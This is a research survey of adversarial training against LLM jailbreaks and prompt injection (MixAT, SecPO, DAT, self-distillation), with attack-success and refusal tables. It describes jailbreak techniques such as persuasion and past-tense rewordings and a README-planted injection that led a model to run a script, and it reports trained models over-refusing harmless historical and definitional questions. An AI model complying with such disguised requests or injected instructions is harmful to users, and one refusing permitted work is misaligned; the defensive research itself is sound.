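The rewordings come from PAP, which uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. One original request was for an article presenting the Khmer Rouge's brutality as a Western propaganda myth. In the rewritten version, more than three times as long, the user recalls elderly neighbours' stories in Cambodia and asks for a thoughtful article on the regime's complexities. Llama-3 refused the original, even with perturbed embeddings, but complied with the rewritten version, which lies outside every ball around the original.

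A training step in MixAT works as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests from the set used for CAT.
2. With probability α, usually one half, replace the requests with PAP rewordings that use randomly chosen strategies.
3. Search the L2 balls around the token embeddings of the resulting text for ten gradient steps. The radius is 0.075, as it was for CAT on Zephyr.
4. Update the model with CAT's losses.

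Dékány and colleagues compare three sets of allowed inputs. Let R(x) be the set of rewordings of a request x, and B(x, ε) the ball of radius ε around its embeddings:

- CAT: B(x, ε)
- DualAT: R(x) ∪ B(x, ε)
- MixAT: { x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

DualAT is a simpler alternative that trains on unperturbed rewordings and on originals perturbed within a ball. MixAT perturbs each rewording within a ball around it. It also perturbs the originals this way in the batches that skip the replacement in step 2, although its formula leaves this out.

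MixAT searches for the worst case only inside the ball. It draws rewordings at random from R(x), so it trains on typical ones and not on the most damaging one.

### The any-attack success rate

Two attacks that each succeed on 40% of requests may succeed on the same requests or on different ones. To capture the difference, Dékány and colleagues report the share of requests on which at least one attack works. If sᵢₐ is 1 when attack a succeeds on request i and 0 otherwise, the any-attack success rate for n requests is

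(1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ sᵢₐ

It can never be lower than the success rate of the best single attack. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B on 40 HarmBench requests, in per cent. The human-written attacks are jailbreak prompts that people had shared online:

| Training | Plain requests | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
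| CAT, released model | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| CAT, retrained | 0 | 25 | 27.5 | 55 | 12.5 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Rewordings only | 17.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |

The last column also counts AutoDAN, which succeeded on at most 2.5% of requests against any of the trained models.

CAT is weak mainly against PAP, TAP and PAIR, the three attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, so it looks much better in tests that omit them. The WARDEN tests by Zhang and colleagues left out all three, and average attack success on Zephyr was 5% to 7.5% for CAT and 1.25% for MixAT.

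### Separating the centres from the balls

MixAT trained for only two passes through the data, whereas CAT had five. Dékány and colleagues therefore retrained CAT on the shorter schedule. They also trained a version of MixAT with α = 1, which uses only balls around rewordings. With the model trained on unperturbed rewordings, this gives a nearly controlled comparison. The last column shows the percentage of prompts answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal:

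| Centres | Balls | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | yes | 47.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 75 | 45.6 |
| Rewordings | no | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Rewordings | yes | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 93.6 |

Training with balls of the same size around the rewordings instead of the original requests lowered the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 75% to 12.5%. Training on the rewordings without the balls gave a rate of 77.5%, so neither the balls nor the rewordings were enough alone.

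The two parts protect against different attacks. Training on rewordings without balls stopped nearly all PAP attacks but left the model open to GCG and human-written jailbreaks, which usually keep the request's wording and add text around it. Training on balls around the original requests protected against those attacks but left the model open to PAP. This fits the theory of Fu and Wang, which covers added suffixes but not rewording.

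MixAT trains on PAP, so the PAP column does not measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack. MixAT does not train on PAIR or TAP, but like PAP, these attacks tend to present a request as something respectable. One PAIR prompt, for example, casts the model as a security researcher demonstrating a database flaw. Training on PAP does help against PAIR and TAP, but it may therefore not help against very different kinds of rewording.

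Perturbing the embeddings of the rewordings within a ball also seems to help when training includes the originals. Dékány and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 in both MixAT and DualAT. MixAT had the lower any-attack success rate at eight of the nine settings. Its rates ranged from 5% to 22.5%, compared with 15% to 72.5% for DualAT.

The perturbations also have to be updated as the model changes during training. A static version of MixAT generated all the training attacks once, against the original model, and the any-attack success rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. PAP does not tune its rewordings to a particular model, so outdated perturbations probably account for most of the increase.

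### Larger models and more requests

Dékány and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models. The table gives the any-attack success rate, followed by the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered:

| Model | Any attack: original | CAT | Rewordings only | MixAT | Harmless answered: original | CAT | Rewordings only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 74.0 |
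| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 82.5 | 70 | 25 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 95 | 100 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 15 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 71.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 92.0 | 47.2 |

MixAT did best on every model, although more than half of the requests still got through on Mistral. On Llama-3-8B, 37.5% got through with DualAT. The figure was 40% for a publicly released Llama-3 model trained with latent adversarial training, but 67.5% for one that Dékány and colleagues trained with the published code.

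With 40 requests, 15% means six successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. The attacks are also partly random: three rounds against the same CAT model gave any-attack success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, and PAIR's success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. MixAT varied only between 12.5% and 17.5%. The gap between CAT and MixAT is too large to be noise, but the gap of three requests between DualAT and MixAT on Zephyr would be weak evidence of a real difference without the results at other values of α.

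A larger test used 240 requests and left out the human-written jailbreaks and GCG, which would have taken six days per model. At least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests against CAT and on 6.7% against MixAT. On the usual 40 requests, the same attacks had never succeeded against MixAT.

Most of the tests used models with weights compressed to four bits. Zephyr models trained and tested without this compression were less robust, with any-attack success rates of 90% for CAT and 22.5% for MixAT.

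### The cost in refusals

After MixAT training, Llama-3-8B answered only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 98% before. Both Qwen models answered less than half. CAT had similar effects, but four of the six models refused more often after MixAT than after CAT.

On Zephyr, the MixAT model answered more harmless requests than the CAT model and still resisted far more attacks, so extra refusals cannot explain its advantage. On Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, a greater tendency to refuse may explain part of the improvement.

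Refusal rates also vary between training runs. Three Zephyr models trained with different random seeds answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests, although they had the same any-attack success rate. The 93.6% result for training with balls around rewordings alone comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence that dropping the original requests makes a model refuse fewer harmless ones.

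MixAT also reduced the quality of ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 85.3 to 62.3 after MixAT and to 71.8 after CAT. Its MMLU score fell by only about two points after MixAT, so multiple-choice testing again failed to detect most of the decline.

To reduce the remaining weakness to GCG, Dékány and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training requests with GCG prompts and put a ball around each one. The any-attack success rate fell to 7.5% on Zephyr, 15% on Llama-3-8B and 5% on Qwen2.5-14B, but training Zephyr took 16 hours instead of about two. When Hu and colleagues attacked this version with prompts sampled from a diffusion language model, it still failed on about three quarters of requests.

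### Embedding attacks against prompt injection

In *MixAT*, embedding perturbations made training on text far more effective. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *SecPO*, where they tried training with embedding attacks to defend against prompt injection. In prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model should carry out the user's task and ignore the hidden instructions.

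Each training example contains a user's request, some data with an injected instruction, a right answer y that addresses the request, and a wrong answer ŷ that follows the injection. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour y over ŷ. The baseline inserts the injections with fixed text templates. For the embedding version, Chen and colleagues added these steps:

1. Insert ten extra vectors into the injected text, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of".
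2. Adjust these vectors for five or ten gradient steps to make ŷ more likely.
3. Update the model with DPO on the result.

They tried three positions for the vectors, each with both numbers of steps, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test used 9,160 examples and six fixed ways of inserting an injection, and counted an example as a failure if any of the six worked. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and GSM8K school mathematics. All figures are percentages:

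| Training | Injections followed | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| Fixed text | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Vectors in random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
| Vectors in random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
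| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

None of the six versions improved on fixed text. Longer searches made the models more secure than shorter ones but damaged their general ability.

### Searching for better injections in text

Chen and colleagues then used an adapted version of PAIR to search for text injections. For each training example, they had one language model propose eight injections in each of 30 rounds and another model score how well each one worked, then kept the best of the 240.

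They also changed the loss. DPO measures the model in training against a frozen copy of the original, and normally both receive the same injected input. The frozen copy tends to obey injections, so staying close to it works against the goal of the training. SecPO gives the frozen copy the input without the injection. With p for the model in training, p₀ for the frozen copy and σ for the logistic function, the loss is

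−log σ( β log [ p(y | injected) / p₀(y | clean) ] − β log [ p(ŷ | injected) / p₀(ŷ | clean) ] )

The next table shows how often injections succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The genetic attack and TAP could try up to 800 injections per example. PISmith trains a language model to write injections and makes ten attempts. None of these three attacks appeared in training:

| Test | Fixed text, DPO | Searched text, DPO | Searched text, SecPO |
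|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Genetic | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

Searched text greatly improved resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, but it did no better than fixed text on the fixed injections when both used DPO. Chen and colleagues tested the embedding versions only on those fixed injections, where their best result was 2.2%, about the same as the 2.3% for searched text. Embedding attacks can therefore damage a model's abilities without improving its score on an easy test, but the experiment did not test whether they would have helped against adaptive attacks.

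### Why the results differ from MixAT's

The choice of test is probably the main reason. With fixed text, the model already followed only 1.8% of the test injections, which left little to improve. MixAT's advantage appeared under attacks that rewrote each request repeatedly.

MixAT's embedding attack perturbs every token of a rewritten request, while Chen and colleagues left the injected text unchanged and added ten vectors for the attack to adjust. They gave no L2 radius, but their search kept the vectors close to where they started. At their step size, ten steps would usually move each coordinate by no more than about 0.005, which is an L2 distance of at most about 0.3 over the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama embedding. This training therefore added filler close to common words in embedding space and did not expose the model to new ways of phrasing an injection.

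The frozen copy may also have contributed. If it received the optimised vectors, as it would in standard DPO, the set-up resembled one that Xhonneux and colleagues had found unstable when developing CAPO.

A general shift towards caution also helps less against prompt injection, because refusing the user's honest request would be a failure.

Chen and colleagues never combined embedding perturbations with text found by search, which would have been the closest equivalent of MixAT. Both studies found that training on new text protects against rewriting attacks much better than training on old text does. The new text need not be tuned to the model being trained. Chen and colleagues reused the injections found against Llama to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The genetic attack's success rate fell from 93.7% to 60.9% with DPO and to 13.3% with the SecPO loss.

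The training examples were simple instructions, but the protection extended to agents that use tools. On AgentDojo, which tests such agents, the genetic attack succeeded in 8.8% of 80 cases against the Qwen model trained with SecPO and in 78.8% against one trained with DPO on fixed text. General ability hardly changed.

Many of the injections that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the model to repair a Python environment, and according to a project's README, the tests would pass only if someone also created and ran a particular script. The model repaired the environment and ran the script.

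## Training on prompts sampled from a language distribution (DAT)

MixAT and SecPO made models more robust by adding new text to the training set, but their developers had to decide what kind of text to add. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed drawing this text from a language model. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), samples prompts that are likely to come before a harmful answer and runs CAT around them. They argue that models adversarially trained within L2 balls still fail on requests in the past tense or in another language because the balls are centred on too few prompts.

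### Past tense and translation

The past-tense failure comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. Each model received 20 rewordings of every request, and one harmful answer was enough to count as a success. They repeated the test with questions about the future. The table gives success rates in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

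| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

These models are old, but the size of the effect is still instructive. Extra attempts explain only part of the effect, since a single past-tense rewording worked for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters more. R2D2's attack success rate in the past tense was 56% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, instead of 98%.

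R2D2 is the only adversarially trained model in the table, and its developers trained it on GCG strings, not within a ball. The experiment therefore shows that training on optimised strings does not protect against a change of tense, but it does not test CAT or LAT. The closest test of models trained within a ball is PoliteHarmBench, where most of the CAT and CAPO models gave fewer harmful answers than the models they were trained from.

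Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50 requests. When the past-tense examples made up 5% of the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With a 2% share, 24% of the attacks still worked, and wrong refusals rose only to 6%. This required no perturbations, but the developers had to know about the weakness first.

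The evidence on translation is less clear. Hu and colleagues list translating a prompt, along with rewriting it in the past tense, as a simple way to get around adversarial training, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work in which common alignment methods tended to carry over to other languages. Sheshadri and colleagues' unlearning also largely transferred from English to Spanish. Both views could be right if transfer depends on how much text in a language the model was trained on.

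### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harmful prompt. A model-specific prompt exploits the quirks of one network. GCG produces prompts of this kind, and they often look like nonsense. A data-specific prompt, such as a past-tense question, is ordinary text that tends to precede the harmful answer in language models' training data. Nobody has to tune it, and it may work on many models because they learned from similar text.

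Searching inside an L2 ball produces examples specific to the model being trained, because the search follows that model's gradient. The search also starts from a request already in the training set, so the population robust risk can stay high.

The distinction is a matter of degree. PAIR's prompts read like ordinary text, but a second model adapts them to the target model's replies. DAT's training prompts are not purely data-specific either, because DAT uses the target model to select them.

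### How DAT chooses its training prompts

An ordinary language model estimates the probability of an answer y given a prompt x. DAT needs the reverse, the distribution of prompts given an answer. A diffusion language model can approximate this because it fills in masked text over several steps and doesn't have to write from left to right, so it can keep an answer fixed and fill in the prompt that precedes it.

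Training then works as follows:

1. Take a harmful behaviour from the training set, together with a harmful answer y that the model should not give.
2. Have the diffusion model sample 1,000 prompts that could precede y.
3. Measure how likely the target model, before any adversarial training, is to answer each prompt with y, and keep the 16 best prompts.
4. Run CAT's embedding search around each of these prompts and update the model with CAT's losses, along with a penalty for changing its behaviour on ordinary conversations.

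With 100 training behaviours, this gives up to 1,600 centres. MixAT also moves the centres to new text, but takes that text from a fixed list of persuasion strategies.

### What the fidelity bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over natural prompts that precede harmful answers, and R_diff the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

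|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is the average error of the diffusion model's prompt distribution, not a radius. The error is measured in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no prompts in common.

The proof compares the two averages over the same harmful answers, so only the distribution of prompts differs. For a fixed answer, changing that distribution can change the average of a loss between −M and M by at most 2M times the total variation distance. Averaging over the answers gives a bound of 2Mε.

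Two averages between −M and M cannot differ by more than 2M, so the bound is useful only if ε is well below 1. At ε = 0.1, the bound is a tenth of that maximum. Hu and colleagues assume that ε is small but do not measure it. Measuring it would require knowing the true distribution of prompts.

Small errors in wording can make ε large. Suppose natural prompts have 64 tokens, and each token has an independent 2% chance of being one the diffusion model never produces. About 73% of natural prompts then contain at least one such token, so ε is at least 0.73. The bound would guarantee very little, yet training on the sampled prompts might still work well.

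The assumption has only indirect support. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger et al., 2025) makes a similar assumption and reports that diffusion models trained on more text produced more effective prompts, as one would expect if more training reduces the error.

The theorem also concerns random samples from the diffusion model, whereas DAT keeps the 16 most effective of 1,000. The selected prompts follow a different distribution, so the bound does not directly apply to them. Even a perfect model of written text might not match what people type into a chat window.

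### Results on five attacks

The tests used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, separate from the training behaviours. Besides GCG and PAIR there were three attacks. Best-of-N makes 1,000 copies of a request, each with random changes to its characters, such as shuffled letters within words and altered capitals. Direct sampling asks the unchanged request 1,000 times. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts sampled from a diffusion model. Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and in the last column the share of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered:

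| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
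| Llama-3-8B, sampled prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT was far more robust than the other defences on both models by the any-attack measure. The 36% on Llama is based on 100 behaviours, so its sampling error is roughly ten points either way, which is small compared with the 41-point gap to MixAT. Hu and colleagues note that the training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, so the last figure in that row doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar requests.

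In the CAT rows, testing Llama with only GCG, Best-of-N and direct sampling would have given an attack success rate of at most 4%, even though prompts that no one had tuned against the model broke it on 88 of 100 behaviours.

### Removing the limit on the radius

Hu and colleagues' appendix lists an attack radius of ten million for both CAT and DAT, on both Llama and Qwen. Distances between token embeddings are tiny by comparison, so the limit had no practical effect, and a small ball can't explain why their CAT baseline failed. Only the gradient steps restricted the perturbations. CAT took 20 steps on both models, while DAT took 20 on Llama and 40 on Qwen.

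Inpainting still succeeded against CAT on 88% of behaviours for Llama and 92% for Qwen. A larger ball did not close the gap.

A ball of unlimited radius contains every text with the same number of tokens as the original request, and the model would have to refuse all of those texts if the search found the worst point in the ball. However, the search takes only 20 gradient steps and usually ends at a point that corresponds to no text. To reach a particular rewording, it would have to move almost every embedding exactly onto that of another token, and its objective does not reward this.

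This is consistent with Fu and Wang, whose robustness bound improves with a larger radius but applies only to strings added to the prompt. The CAT models with unlimited radius resisted such strings, with GCG succeeding on only 4% and 9% of behaviours.

Hu and colleagues did not train CAT at several radii, so we can't tell from their results whether a small ball would have done better or worse than an unlimited one. But the weakness also appears with small balls, since MixAT's published radius is 0.075 and Inpainting broke its models on about three quarters of behaviours.

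### What the sampled prompts and the perturbations contribute

The "sampled prompts only" row in the table is DAT without the embedding search. Inpainting broke this model on 23% of behaviours, against 32% for DAT, a difference that could be chance. But Best-of-N broke it on 88%, so its any-attack rate was the same as CAT's. CAT had the opposite weakness, stopping Best-of-N's random changes to spelling but failing on sampled prompts. Dékány and colleagues had found that MixAT also depends on both of its parts.

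Hu and colleagues also varied the number of centres, which are the prompts sampled for each behaviour. As this number rose from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at about 40%. Even with one prompt per behaviour, the success rate was lower than the 88% for CAT. The main table has 32% for a model also trained with 16 prompts per behaviour, so part of these differences may come from training settings.

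In another experiment, they trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 sampled prompts. Among models equally willing to answer harmless requests, inpainting succeeded on 61% of behaviours after this training, compared with 22% after training on the 16 most effective prompts. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour also worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones.

The experiment shows that prompts which work on the undefended model make better training data. Hu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that training prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful prompts. But all the prompts came from the same diffusion model and were selected by how the target model responded to them, not by how natural they were, so the experiment does not separate naturalness from effectiveness.

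Their explanation of why MixAT did badly on Inpainting has a similar gap. They suggest that the cause is its training on model-specific attacks such as GCG, but GCG supplied only about a tenth of the training requests in that version. Most of the rewritten text came from PAP, which does not tune its rewordings to a model. A more likely reason is that PAP's text is too uniform, since it always tries to persuade.

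### One attack accounts for most of the advantage

DAT trains on prompts from a diffusion model, and its advantage appears mainly against an attack that also samples prompts from a diffusion model. LLaDA-8B is the only diffusion model Hu and colleagues list, so the training and test prompts probably both came from it. The test used new behaviours, so it is a fair test of generalisation to new topics but not to new ways of writing.

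The table allows a rough calculation without Inpainting. The share of behaviours that at least one of the other four attacks broke must be no lower than the highest of their separate rates and no higher than the sum:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13 to 17% | 14 to 34% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 to 10% | 5 to 7% |
| DAT | 8 to 18% | 5 to 8% |

On these four attacks, DAT beat CAT on Qwen, where it also had twice as many search steps, but was not clearly better on Llama. MixAT did about as well as DAT or better on both models.

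A model trained on one family of attacks can look more robust than it is when the test uses the same family. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacking model learns through reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, and a defending model trains on the rewrites. When the researchers replaced these rewrites with prompts from PAIR and left everything else the same, the defender resisted PAIR well but did much worse against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. The average reduction in attack success was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the original method. DAT may suffer less from this problem because prompts from a diffusion model are probably more varied than PAIR's, but the Inpainting column cannot show whether it does.

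DAT also hasn't been tested on the two failures that began the argument, since none of the five attacks puts requests into the past tense or translates them. Some sampled prompts may be questions about the past, but Hu and colleagues report no separate figures for them. The past-tense test would be easy to run, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their rewordings and used the same set of 100 requests.

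### A second test of the released models

In October 2026, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested the released DAT models with their own implementation of the same five attacks. The table compares their success rates with Hu and colleagues', in per cent:

| Model | PAIR: Hu | PAIR: re-test | Inpainting: Hu | Inpainting: re-test | Any attack: Hu | Any attack: re-test |
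|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 30 | 70 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 15 | 56 | 94 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 9 | 48 | 92 | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8 | 38 | 32 | 15 | 36 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 45 | 92 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 0 | 35 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 44 |

The Inpainting result still holds, and the DAT model based on Llama did even better than before. But PAIR succeeded much more often against every model, including the undefended ones, so the new implementation is stronger. Against the Qwen model with DAT, PAIR's successes rose from 0 to 35, which accounts for almost all of the rise in the any-attack rate from 18% to 44%.

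PAIR rewrites requests in ordinary language, so these failures are close to the kind that DAT should prevent. The sampled prompts evidently do not cover every rewrite that repeated attempts can find.

The re-test also contains better evidence for DAT than the original test did. The attacks other than Inpainting together broke the Llama model trained with DAT on 38% to 40% of behaviours and the one trained with LAT on at least 56%. DAT therefore kept an advantage against attacks that do not use its generator, although the comparison is loose because the two models had different training data. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not re-test CAT or MixAT, so it is still unknown whether DAT would beat MixAT against the stronger version of PAIR.

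### Refusals of harmless requests

DAT made both models answer far fewer harmless requests that sound harmful. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the share answered fell by about 20 percentage points on Llama and 28 on Qwen. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a different judge and found larger drops, from 80.0% to 42.4% on Llama and from 84.0% to 50.0% on Qwen. MMLU scores changed by less than two points in both sets of tests.

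CAT and MixAT have similar drawbacks. Hu and colleagues also varied the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour and the number of search steps. At any given rate of answering harmless requests, DAT resisted Inpainting better than CAT or MixAT. When they tuned DAT to answer harmless requests about as often as the original model, it was still about as robust as the earlier methods. They again measured robustness only by Inpainting in these comparisons.

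After DAT, the Qwen model refused 14 of the 25 harmless questions about historical events in XSTest and 19 of the 25 requests for definitions. The original model refused none of these. A model could withstand past-tense attacks just by refusing questions about history, so a proper test would also need harmless historical questions.

DAT's refusals are also unusually uniform. Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests from each model. The original Qwen gave 99,699 different replies, while the DAT version gave 268, and 99.66% of its replies were identical. Training made its standard refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that.", more likely and every other form of refusal they tested far less likely. DAT widens the range of training prompts, but the desired answer is still one fixed sentence, as in CAT.

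To see how the Qwen model behaves away from that sentence, they started its answer with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer. Its explicit refusals disappeared, but it seldom went on to comply. It usually stopped at once or repeated the same token.

Their own method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), trains on a model's actual replies. The model answers a disguised harmful request, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request supplies the target for each token of the reply. Since the copy tends to steer back towards a refusal, the model learns to recover after it has begun to comply. ASD uses text attacks to disguise the requests and does not perturb embeddings.

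Two rounds of ASD on the Qwen model with DAT lowered the any-attack rate from 44% to 1%, but also lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 50.0% to 35.2%. The training used every type of attack in the test except direct sampling, though on different behaviours, so the 1% is not evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks. It does show that adding text from several sources can remove most of the weakness to PAIR that remained after training with sampled prompts and an unlimited ball.
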